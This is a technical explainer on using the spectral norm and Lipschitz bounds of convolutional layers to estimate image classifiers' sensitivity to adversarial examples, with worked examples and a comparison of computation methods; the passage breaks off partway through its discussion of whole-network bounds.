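# The spectral norm of a layer's weights as a measure of a convolutional network's sensitivity to adversarial samples

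## What the spectral norm measures and where the idea came from

The spectral norm of a layer in a neural network is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a change in its input. It depends only on the weights. Since 2013 researchers have used it to estimate how easily a small, deliberate change to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Much of that work concerns convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small grids of weights, called kernels, across it.

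### Adversarial samples and robust accuracy

An adversarial sample is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to 1988 and to 2004 work on spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make such samples by gradient optimization. One group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), introduced the more common name, "adversarial examples".

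Their procedure takes an image and a wrong label, and looks for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that makes the classifier output that label while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is generally infeasible for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard optimizer. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an adversarial sample that was hard to tell apart from the original by eye. Random noise was far less damaging. On one small network for handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the images. The effect of a change evidently depends heavily on its direction, and the spectral norm measures how much a layer's weights can amplify a change in the worst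 direction.

To compare classifiers, researchers limit the attacker's changes to a perturbation budget, written ε and measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single pixel value moves, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The choice of norm matters because the spectral norm is defined using Euclidean length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a change of 8/255 in each has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

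Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may make any change within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run attacks on the classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might fool it on more images, so a reported robust accuracy means little without the attack and the budget. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

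The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial samples generated against it as it learns. Vassilev and colleagues credit the method to Goodfellow and colleagues and its further development to Madry and colleagues. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried something like it in 2013. They kept a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial samples for each layer of a small digit network and got its ordinary test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. Adversarial training takes extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255, while the best ordinary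 classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images.

### Singular values, the spectral norm and the Lipschitz constant

Running AutoAttack on a large model is a fair amount of work, and it yields a verdict on one budget and one set of images. The attraction of the spectral norm is that it needs no images and no attack. To see what it does measure, it helps to write the network as a chain of simple steps:

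f(x) = W_L φ( … φ(W_2 φ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2) … ) + b_L

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a list of constants, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. In most convolutional networks φ is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A convolution can be written as a large matrix of mostly zeros, because each of its outputs is a weighted sum of inputs. The constants b can be ignored when measuring sensitivity, because they shift the outputs for two different inputs by the same amount, which cancels in the difference.

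That leaves the matrices. If one takes all the vectors of length 1 and multiplies each by a matrix W, the results form an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The lengths of its semi-axes are the singular values of W, and the largest singular value is the spectral norm:

σ(W) = max over v ≠ 0 of ‖Wv‖₂ / ‖v‖₂

For example, the matrix diag(3, 0.5) multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5. Its singular values are 3 and 0.5, so its spectral norm is 3. A change of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.3 if it is along the first coordinate, 0.05 if it is along the second, and about 0.215 if it is split evenly between them. No change of length 0.1 can come out longer than 0.3, so an attacker who knows the matrix will pick the first coordinate.

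When the input has two coordinates, a random change affects the output nearly as much as the attacker's, but this no longer holds when there are many. Suppose a matrix with 1,000 inputs has one singular value of 3 and 999 of 0.5. A random input change of length 0.1 then typically changes the output by about 0.05, because almost all of it lies in directions that the matrix shrinks, while the worst change of the same length changes the output by 0.3. This at least partly explains why noise did so little harm to the digit network.

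ReLU can reduce these figures but never increase them. Suppose ReLU follows the matrix diag(3, 0.5). At the input (−1, 1), the matrix's first output is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 changes that output to −2.7, which ReLU also turns into 0, so the final output stays the same. At (1, 1), the same increase changes the final output by the full 0.3. The spectral norm of the matrix is 3 in both cases.

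The Lipschitz constant extends the idea from matrices to functions of any kind. For a function f it is the smallest number L such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ L ‖u − v‖₂

for every pair of inputs u and v. Put differently, it is the largest ratio of output change to input change. A global constant covers all pairs of inputs, and a local one covers only pairs in the neighbourhood of a particular input. For a matrix the global constant is exactly the spectral norm. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the constants of the usual nonlinear functions as well. ReLU has a constant of 1. Sigmoid and softmax, for which earlier papers had reported 1, turn out to have constants of 1/4 and 1/2, so anyone who relied on the old figures overstated the sensitivity of networks that contain them.

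### The layer bounds of 2013

The same 2013 paper that named adversarial samples first applied these quantities to them. Szegedy and colleagues had found the samples by search and wanted to measure a network's instability from its parameters. For each layer, they looked for a number L_k that caps how much the layer can enlarge a change in its input. Since ReLU never enlarges a change, the cap for a layer that ends in ReLU is at most the spectral norm of its weights. Max-pooling does not enlarge changes either, because it only keeps the largest value in each small patch and discards the rest. For a fully connected layer, they could compute the norm directly from the weight matrix, and for a convolutional layer they derived a formula from the Fourier transform of the kernels. The product of the caps then limits how much the whole network can enlarge a change.

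They applied this to AlexNet, the ImageNet classifier of Krizhevsky and colleagues, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers.

| Layer | Weights | Upper bound, from Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 kernels, 11 × 11, over 3 channels | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 kernels, 5 × 5, over 96 channels | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 kernels, 3 × 3, over 256 channels | 7 |
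| Convolution 4 | 384 kernels, 3 × 3, over 384 channels | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 kernels, 3 × 3, over 384 channels | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 inputs, 4,096 outputs | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 inputs, 1,000 outputs | 4 |

Every bound is above 1. A change of length 0.1 in the image could grow to length 0.275 after the first layer, which illustrates the paper's remark that instability can appear as early as the first convolution. Four of the five convolutional layers have much larger bounds than any of the fully connected layers.

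They wrote that a large bound does not automatically mean that adversarial samples exist, since the network may never reach the bound, but that a small bound guarantees there are none. The guarantee holds only if the bound is small compared with the gap between the score of the predicted class and the scores of the others, because even modest amplification of a perturbation can change the prediction when two classes are nearly tied. On AlexNet the bounds were large, so they neither ruled out adversarial samples nor showed that any existed. The authors claimed only that the values were consistent with the samples they had found.

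They also said that the bounds were not meant to explain why adversarial samples carry over from one network to another. In their digit experiments, they made samples for one network, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, and tested the samples on a second network of the same design, trained on a separate half of the data. The second network got 43% of them wrong, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. A norm computed from one network's weights cannot show which directions another network shares. They proposed penalizing each layer's bound during training, which they thought might reduce the networks' error.

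The guarantee covers a network only if one also accounts for every step between the weight matrices, a condition that has become more important since 2013. Szegedy and colleagues considered one normalization step, contrast normalization, and found that its cap depends on a constant in its formula and need not be 1. Many later networks use batch normalization, which rescales each feature according to its values across a batch of inputs. If a feature is tiny across the whole batch, rescaling divides it by a tiny number, which magnifies any change in it. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) build networks in which every weight matrix is orthogonal and so has a spectral norm of exactly 1. Judged by their weight norms alone, these networks would seem stable, but the paper proves that the Lipschitz constant of the whole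 network can still grow exponentially with the number of layers.

The proof covers the worst case, with weights chosen to produce it, and concerns normalization by the batch's own statistics. A classifier in use normally relies on stored statistics instead, which makes normalization a fixed rescaling that one can fold into the layer's weights before computing the norm. However, in experiments by Soleymani and colleagues on three image collections, including CIFAR-10, networks with normalization lost much more accuracy to noise that added new directions to the input's structure than to equally strong noise that stayed within the existing ones. The effect is therefore probably not limited to the proof's constructed case, and norms computed from the raw weights of a batch-normalized network deserve some suspicion.

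### Rating a model and flagging an input

Researchers have wanted measures of sensitivity for two purposes. The first is to rate how easily small changes to a model's inputs can change its output, perhaps to compare it with another model or train a better one. The second is to decide whether a particular image is an adversarial sample. These purposes belong to separate lines of defence. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, distinguish making a model robust from detecting that someone has perturbed its input, and Bunzel likewise lists adversarial training and detectors as different families.

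The spectral norm of a layer's weights was first used to rate models, and most of the literature still uses it that way. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017), by Yoshida and Miyato, took up the suggestion of using it as a training penalty. They observe that most networks in practical use are nonlinear only because of piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. Around a given input, such a network behaves like a single matrix, and keeping each layer's norm small keeps that matrix's norm small as well. *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) makes the stronger claim that a small σ(W) indicates that the model is insensitive to changes in its input. This is true by definition for a single layer, but the whole model's sensitivity also depends on all the other layers and on whatever sits between them.

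The spectral norm cannot, however, be used to detect whether a particular input is adversarial, because it depends only on the weights, which stay fixed after training unless someone retrains the model. It is the same for a clean photograph, an adversarial copy of that photograph, and random noise, just as the norm of diag(3, 0.5) was 3 at both of the points above although the layer behaved quite differently at each. A detector that compared the norm with a threshold would therefore flag every input or none. Roth and colleagues make the same point about the product of the layer norms, which they call "data-independent".

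A formula in Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, shows where an individual input can come in. They consider a network with one hidden layer, with first-layer weights W and second-layer weights V, and an attacker who may change each of d pixel values by at most ε. However the attacker uses that budget, the score of a wrong class i minus the score of the correct class j cannot rise above

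f_ij(x) + ε √d · σ(W) · ‖V_i − V_j‖₂

where f_ij(x) is that same difference for the unaltered image x, and V_i and V_j are the second-layer weights for the two classes. The factor √d converts a limit on each pixel into a limit on Euclidean length. For a given pair of classes, everything after the plus sign is the same for all images, so one can compute it once for the model and store it. All the variation from image to image is in the first term, which comes from running the network on x.

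Scores meant to help with detection therefore use the network's internal response to an input. For example, *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) also gives each layer a sensitivity score, but computes it by comparing the layer's activations on a clean image and on an adversarial version of that image. In a 19-layer network for CIFAR-10, the scores indicated that layer 7 was a good place to attach a detector. Computing the scores requires both versions of an image, so a designer can use them to choose a layer in advance, but not to judge whether a single image is adversarial when its clean original is unavailable.

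## How to compute the spectral norm of a convolutional layer

The spectral norm of a convolutional layer is the norm of its layer matrix M, which maps the layer's flattened input to its flattened output. Unlike a fully connected layer, a convolutional layer stores only its kernels, not M itself. M depends on the kernel weights, the input size, the padding, and the stride.

### From a kernel to the layer matrix

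Take an input of eight numbers in a row and the kernel [1, 2, 1]. Each output is twice the number at that position plus its left and right neighbours. At the two ends one neighbour is missing. With zero padding the layer puts a zero there. With circular padding it takes the number from the opposite end, as if the row were bent into a ring. The layer matrix is

```
2 1 0 0 0 0 0 c
1 2 1 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 2 1 0 0 0 0
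0 0 1 2 1 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 2 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 1 2 1 0
0 0 0 0 0 1 2 1
c 0 0 0 0 0 1 2
```

where c is 1 for circular padding and 0 for zero padding. With circular padding the norm is exactly 4: raise all eight inputs by the same amount, and every output rises by 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 times that amount. With zero padding the two end outputs rise by only 3 times, and the norm is 2 + 2cos(π/9), about 3.88.

Images add a second dimension and channels, which are parallel grids of values such as red, green and blue, or the features that an earlier layer computed. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, write M as a grid of blocks, one for each pair of an output channel and an input channel. Each block is a two-dimensional version of the matrix above. A layer with 3 × 3 kernels and 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 feature map has 36,864 weights, but its M is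 a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix. Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025), in *LFA applied to CNNs*, timed the brute-force method of building and decomposing M. It took 0.30 seconds for a matrix with 1,024 rows and over 400 seconds for one with 16,384 rows. At 65,536 rows, they were close to the limit of their computer's memory.

Stride is the distance the kernel moves between outputs. A stride of 2 keeps every second row of M (in two dimensions, every second row and column of output positions), and a layer without padding drops the rows at the edges. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses the fact that deleting rows cannot raise a spectral norm to show that a strided or unpadded layer has a norm no larger than the same layer with padding and a stride of 1. In the example with zero padding, a stride of 2 lowers the norm from 3.88 to about 2.74, and removing the padding instead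 lowers it only to about 3.82.

### The reshaped-kernel shortcut

Because M is so large, Yoshida and Miyato used a shortcut for their training penalty, and Miyato and colleagues used it again in 2018 to train image generators. They rearranged the kernel into a small matrix, with one row for each output channel and one column for each weight that feeds into that channel, and computed the norm of this matrix instead of M's. For [1, 2, 1], the small matrix is a single row with norm √(1 + 4 + 1) = √6, about 2.45, while the norm of the layer is 4 or 3.88.

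The small matrix describes what the layer does to a single window of its input, and *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) accordingly calls it a window map. It is also a block of rows cut out of M, so its norm cannot exceed σ(M) as long as at least one window fits entirely inside the input. What it leaves out is overlap. Each input value lies in several windows, so a change to it reaches several outputs. With a k × k kernel and a stride of 1, each value lies in at most k² windows, so the windows taken together have at most k² times the squared length of the input. It follows that

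σ(reshaped kernel) ≤ σ(M) ≤ k · σ(reshaped kernel)

In one dimension the factor is √k, so the norm for [1, 2, 1] is between 2.45 and 4.24. The reshaped norm is an upper bound only after it is multiplied by k, although Van Betteray and colleagues describe the reshaped norm itself as a loose upper bound.

The error varies from kernel to kernel, so the shortcut can misorder layers when comparing their sensitivity. The kernel [0, 3, 0] has a reshaped norm and a layer norm of 3. The shortcut makes it look more sensitive than [1, 2, 1], although it is less sensitive.

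Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, measured the shortcut's error in a version of AlexNet with two convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. When they used the shortcut to hold each reshaped kernel at a norm of 1.60, the norms of the layers themselves were 7.72 and 7.45. Controlling the norm of M instead gave both layers a norm of 1.60.

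Using the reshaped kernel's norm also saves little time. In Farnia and colleagues' comparisons on CIFAR-10, training with the correct norm took 0.98 to 1.11 times as long as training with the reshaped kernel's norm. Sedghi and colleagues found their exact method faster when they clipped all of a layer's singular values after every training step. It took 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches, while clipping the reshaped kernel took 14,490. They suggest the exact method was faster because a graphics processor can do most of its work in parallel.

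### Power iteration

Luo and colleagues call power iteration, which dates from 1929, the standard way to estimate the norm of a linear layer. It never needs M in memory, only a way to apply it:

1. Draw a random vector u in the shape of the layer's input and scale it to length 1.
2. Apply the layer without its bias, which gives Mu.
3. Apply the transpose of the layer to the result, which gives MᵀMu.
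4. Divide by the length of that vector, and call the result the new u.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. At any point the estimate of σ(M) is ‖Mu‖₂.

It works because u is a sum of parts along M's singular directions, and each round multiplies each part by the square of its singular value. The part with the largest singular value grows fastest and eventually dominates the others.

For a convolutional layer, step 2 is the ordinary convolution and step 3 is a transposed convolution, which the major deep-learning libraries include. Farnia and colleagues use the layer's stride and padding in both steps, so the method works for any combination of stride and padding.

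The eight-number example with zero padding shows the typical behaviour. Start from u = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is not random but keeps the arithmetic short. Applying the layer gives (2, 1, 0, …), whose length, 2.24, is the initial estimate. M happens to equal its own transpose here, so applying it again gives (5, 4, 1, 0, …), which has length √42. After scaling and one more application, the estimate is 3.20. It continues as follows:

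| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ(M) | 2.24 | 3.20 | 3.48 | 3.74 | 3.85 | 3.88 |

Because u has length 1, the estimate ‖Mu‖₂ always approaches σ(M) from below. Stopping early therefore makes a layer look less sensitive than it is.

The number of rounds needed depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. In the example they are 3.88 and 3.53, so each round shrinks the unwanted second part, relative to the first, by a factor of (3.53/3.88)², or 0.83. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, show a case in which power iteration had still not converged after 2,000 rounds, though their test required agreement down to numerical zero. When the two largest singular values nearly coincide, u may take many rounds to settle on a direction, even though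 ‖Mu‖₂ is already within a fraction of a percent of the spectral norm. Delattre and colleagues ran 100 rounds for their own reference values.

The usual rule is to stop once the estimate barely changes, but the remaining error can be larger than the last change. In the example, the estimate rises by only 0.008 between rounds 10 and 11, to 3.861, and is still 0.018 too low. A better check is to compute MᵀMu − ‖Mu‖₂² u, which is zero exactly when u is a singular direction. Even then, u might not be the direction with the largest singular value, so it is worth repeating the run from a few random starts and keeping the largest estimate.

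During training, researchers use far fewer rounds, because the weights change little from one step to the next and the previous u remains a good starting point. Farnia and colleagues run one round per training step. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, suggest one round every ten steps when the learning rate is small. This is reasonable for a penalty that only has to push the weights in roughly the right direction, but a published measurement of a finished model should use more rounds.

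It is also risky when a guarantee depends on the number. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) divides each kernel by its layer's estimated norm whenever that exceeds 1, so that no layer can enlarge a change. It uses an exact Fourier norm when practical and five rounds of power iteration otherwise. It states that the resulting norm is at most 1 in both cases, but with five rounds the norm may still exceed 1. In the example, dividing by the five-round estimate of 3.74 would leave a layer with a norm of 1.04, and such small excesses multiply over many layers.

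### Power iteration by automatic differentiation

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, found a way to run power iteration without writing a transpose at all. Let f(x) = Mx + b be the layer, bias included, and define

g(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(0)‖₂²

Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so g(x) is half the squared length of Mx, and its gradient is MᵀMx, the vector that steps 2 and 3 produce. Deep-learning libraries can compute gradients automatically, so each round consists of taking the gradient of g at the current vector and scaling it to length 1. After the last round, ‖f(u) − f(0)‖₂ is the estimate of the spectral norm.

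The method gives the same estimates as ordinary power iteration, so it also converges slowly and approaches the spectral norm from below. It is less prone to programming errors because it runs the layer's own code, so the stride and padding are automatically correct. It also works on any affine operation, including a convolution with its batch-normalization rescaling folded in.

### The Fourier method

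Circular padding allows an exact alternative. The layer can change only the height and position of a wave that fits a whole number of cycles into the input. For [1, 2, 1] on eight positions, the layer multiplies the height of a wave with j cycles by 2 + 2cos(2πj/8), which is 4, 3.41, 2, 0.59 and 0 for j from 0 to 4. With one channel, these factors are the singular values, so the spectral norm is 4, reached at j = 0, the constant input from before.

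When there are several channels, a wave in one input channel can appear in every output channel, but only at the same frequency. Each frequency therefore has its own small matrix, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. Sedghi and colleagues prove that the singular values of M are exactly those of all the small matrices put together. The norm of the layer is the largest of the small matrices' norms, and two lines of Python are enough to compute it:

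```
P = numpy.fft.fft2(kernel, (n, n), axes=(0, 1))
norm = numpy.linalg.norm(P, 2, axis=(2, 3)).max()
```

The code requires the kernel's two spatial dimensions to come first. The PyTorch library puts the channels first, so one must reorder its kernels before running the code.

For an n × n input with m input and m output channels, the running time of the Fourier method grows as n²m²(m + log n), while that of decomposing the layer's full matrix M directly grows as n⁶m³. For a layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 map, the Fourier method needs 4,096 Fourier transforms and then 1,024 decompositions of 64 × 64 matrices, instead of one decomposition of a matrix with 65,536 rows.

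As Sedghi and colleagues describe it, the method assumes a stride of 1. In 2021, *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* still used power iteration for strided layers, for lack of a known practical way to list their singular values. Yang and colleagues describe a Fourier version that handles strides by splitting the kernel first. With a stride of 2, for instance, the kernel [1, 2, 1] splits into [2] and [1, 1], which act like kernels on two separate input channels. On eight positions with circular padding, this gives a norm of √8, or about 2.83.

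The assumption of circular padding is the more serious limitation, since most networks pad with zeros. Van Betteray and colleagues compared the singular values under circular and zero padding for layers with 16 channels. The values differed clearly on 4 × 4 inputs, but the difference had faded by 32 × 32. The one-dimensional example shows the same pattern, with a zero-padded norm of 3.62 on four positions, 3.88 on eight and 3.99 on 32, against 4 with circular padding. The norm computed with circular padding is therefore fairly accurate for the early layers of an image classifier. It may be less accurate for the last layers, because feature maps shrink through the network and often end up at 4 × 4 in CIFAR-10 classifiers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, also warns that methods built on circular padding can be far off for layers that pad differently.

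The circular norm can be smaller than the zero-padded one. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proves that the zero-padded norm never exceeds the largest response over all frequencies, but the Fourier method samples only the frequencies that fit the input exactly, and the peak may fall between them. For example, the kernel [1, −2, 1] on seven positions has a norm of 3.80 with circular padding and 3.85 with zero padding. Running the Fourier method at size n + k − 1 gives a guaranteed upper bound for a k × k kernel, because the zero-padded layer matrix is a submatrix of the circular layer matrix for an input that is k − 1 positions longer and wider.

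### How long the methods take

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) timed both methods on a graphics processor for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The times are in seconds for 100 computations of the norm.

| Kernel size | Input channels | Output channels | Scaman and Virmaux | Sedghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 32 | 32 | 26.5 | 5.75 |
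| 3 × 3 | 32 | 128 | 27.4 | 6.92 |
| 3 × 3 | 128 | 256 | 29.0 | 98.0 |
| 3 × 3 | 256 | 512 | 59.4 | 490 |
| 5 × 5 | 256 | 128 | 59.7 | 91.5 |
| 5 × 5 | 512 | 256 | 255 | 523 |

The Fourier method is about four times as fast for the two layers with few channels, but power iteration is faster for all the others, by a factor of eight in the fourth row. This is because the computation needed for a convolution grows with the square of the number of channels, whereas that needed for the Fourier method grows roughly with the cube. Both grow with the area of the input, so a larger image slows the two methods about equally. The time for power iteration also depends directly on the number of rounds.

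Speed matters mainly when the norm is part of the training objective, because training then computes it thousands of times for every layer. For a finished model, even the slowest entry takes only about five seconds per norm.

Liang and Huang prefer two other norms for that purpose. The ℓ∞ norm of a layer is the most that any output value can change when no input value changes by more than 1. For a convolution, it equals the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any output channel. The ℓ1 norm is the largest sum of absolute weights applied to any one input value. Computing either one 100 times took at most 0.024 seconds. The spectral norm σ(M) is at most the square root of their product. For the kernel [1, 2, 1], both norms are 4, so the bound is also 4, the same as the circular norm. The bound can be much too high when a kernel has positive and negative weights that partly cancel.

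### Pan and Mishra's approximation

In *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Pan and Mishra try to make the Fourier method fast enough to use in training. They first split each two-dimensional kernel into two one-dimensional ones. Some kernels split exactly. For example, the Sobel kernel, an edge detector, is the column (1, 2, 1) times the row (−1, 0, 1), so sliding the column and then the row over an image has the same effect as sliding the whole kernel. If a kernel does not split exactly, they use the largest term of its singular value decomposition, which is the closest kernel that does. They then compute the norm of each part from its Fourier transform and add these norms to the training loss.

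Training VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on photographs of German traffic signs took 14.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) without any penalty, 29.1 seconds with the earlier power-iteration penalty and 18.1 seconds with the paper's new penalty. The new method therefore saves 38% of the earlier method's time. The paper gives the saving as 60.5%, which is how much longer the earlier method takes than the new one.

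The approximation does not always measure the norm accurately. Splitting the kernel introduces little error only if one term dominates, which Pan and Mishra argue is usual for image filters. With circular padding, a 3 × 3 kernel with 1, 2 and 1 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a layer norm of 4, but the closest kernel that splits keeps only the central 2 and has a norm of 2. The theorem behind the Fourier step covers only a single channel with circular padding, but the training procedure also applies the step to fully connected layers, where it can fail. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has a norm of 1, but the largest entry of its Fourier transform is 2.

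The printed algorithm also seems to contain a mistake. It keeps only the largest Fourier entry, transforms back and returns the largest entry of the result, which is the correct answer divided by the number of entries. For [1, 2, 1] on eight positions, it returns 0.5 instead of 4. The paper's theorem implies that an implementation should return the magnitude of the largest Fourier entry itself.

### Upper bounds and newer methods

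Power iteration approaches the norm from below, but a safety guarantee requires an upper bound. Several groups have looked for fast ways to compute one.

*Fantastic Four* (2019) bounds the norm by reshaping the kernel in four ways and multiplying the smallest resulting norm by a factor for the kernel's size. In the network tested, this bound was within 1.5 times the exact norm for every layer except the first. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, keep the kernel as a four-dimensional array and multiply the spectral norm defined for such arrays by a constant. Neither bound depends on the size of the input, so the same value holds for a layer at every image resolution.

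Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives upper bounds that converge to the exact value. It repeatedly replaces a matrix G with GᵀG, which squares all its singular values. After a few rounds the largest singular value is much larger than the others, so the square root of the sum of the squared entries is almost equal to it. Taking the appropriate root then undoes the squarings and gives the bound. For the zero-padded matrix for [1, 2, 1], the bound starts at 6.78 and falls to 4.73, 4.12, 3.93 and 3.89 over four rounds. The last value is within 0.2% of the norm, while power iteration needed more than ten rounds to get that close from its poor starting point. In the test where power iteration had not converged after 2,000 rounds, Gram iteration needed fewer than 12.

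Each round takes more computation, however, because it multiplies whole matrices. Delattre and colleagues therefore apply the iteration to the small matrices of the Fourier method rather than to M, which limits it to circular padding. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, extend it to zero padding by convolving the kernel with itself instead of multiplying matrices. This version does not depend on the input's size, so for [1, 2, 1] it returns 4 at every round, a valid upper bound that never falls to 3.88.

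Work from 2025 has mostly refined existing methods. Van Betteray and colleagues replace the fast Fourier transform with a direct sum over the kernel's few weights at each frequency, which gives the same result and removes the log n term from the computational complexity. With 16 channels, this made the computation 1.09 times as fast on 256 × 256 inputs and 1.44 times as fast on 16,384 × 16,384 inputs, but the older method was faster on 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 inputs. Few classifiers have layers close to the sizes at which the gain is large. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny uses PowerQR, a method related to power iteration, to find several of the largest singular values together. This can be useful because it also shows the gap between them, which determines how quickly the estimate converges.

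| Method | Result | Stride | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaped kernel | Lower bound, up to k times too small | Ignored | Ignored |
| Power iteration, with a transpose or automatic differentiation | Approaches the norm from below | Any | Any |
| Fourier method | Exact | 1, or more with slicing | Circular |
| Gram iteration, 2023 version | Approaches the norm from above | 1 | Circular |
| Gram iteration, 2024 version | Upper bound | 1 | Zero |
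| *Fantastic Four* | Upper bound | 1 | Circular or zero |

For a finished model, the most convincing measurement combines a lower and an upper bound on the spectral norm. About 100 rounds of power iteration with the layer's real stride and padding give the lower bound, and the Fourier norm at size n + k − 1 gives the upper bound. For a zero-padded layer, the upper bound holds at any stride, but it may be well above the true norm when the stride is greater than 1. If the two bounds are close, a paper can report either one.

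### What to report beside the number

The norm computed for the kernel [1, 2, 1] was 2.45, 2.74, 2.83, 3.82, 3.88 or 4, depending on the settings and the method. A reader can reproduce a published norm or compare it with others only if it comes with the following details.

| Detail | What to state | Entry for the zero-padded example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Name, kernel size, channels and stride, and whether the weights include any batch-normalization rescaling | Kernel [1, 2, 1], one channel, stride 1, no rescaling |
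| Input size | Height and width of the feature map that enters this layer, not of the original image | Eight positions |
| Padding | The padding the network uses and, if different, the padding the method assumes | Zero for both |
| Method | Its name, and whether the result is exact, a lower bound or an upper bound | Power iteration, lower bound |
| Iterations | Number of rounds, number of starting vectors and the change in the last round | 20 rounds, one start, change below 0.001 |

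## What one layer's norm says about the whole network

The effect of an attacker's change to an image depends on how far it moves the network's output scores. A layer's spectral norm limits how much that layer alone can amplify a change in its input. Multiplying the norms of all the layers gives a limit for the whole network, though usually a very loose one.

### The product bound

Let Δ₀ be a change in the image and Δ_k the resulting change in the output of layer k. The weights of layer k can lengthen a change by a factor of at most σ(W_k), and ReLU cannot lengthen it any further, so

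‖Δ_k‖₂ ≤ σ(W_k) · ‖Δ_{k−1}‖₂

Applying this to each of a network's K layers in turn gives the product bound on its global Lipschitz constant:

L ≤ σ(W_1) · σ(W_2) · … · σ(W_K)

If eight layers each have a norm of 3, the bound is 3⁸ = 6,561, so a change of length 0.01 in the image can move the scores by a distance of at most 65.6.

Real networks give similar or larger figures. The eight AlexNet bounds that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013 multiply to about 793,000. Scaman and Virmaux got 36.2 million for AlexNet with different trained weights. Their figure is 46 times larger, but over eight layers that is an average factor of only 1.6 per layer.

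Many newer networks are not simple chains, so the bound needs rules for branches. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives three. If two parts of a network have constants L₁ and L₂, the combined constant is at most L₁L₂ when one runs after the other, L₁ + L₂ when their outputs are added, and √(L₁² + L₂²) when their outputs are placed side by side. Residual networks such as ResNet-18, an image classifier, consist mostly of blocks that add their input to their output. Even if every layer in a block has a norm of 1, the block can still double a change in its input. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so its bound is 2⁸ = 256 when every layer norm is 1.

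### Why networks rarely reach the bound

A change reaches the product bound only if it leaves each layer in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer is diag(3, 0.5) and the second is diag(0.5, 3). The product bound is 9, but the first layer triples a change in the first coordinate and the second layer then halves it. A change in the second coordinate is halved and then tripled, so the largest amplification is 1.5.

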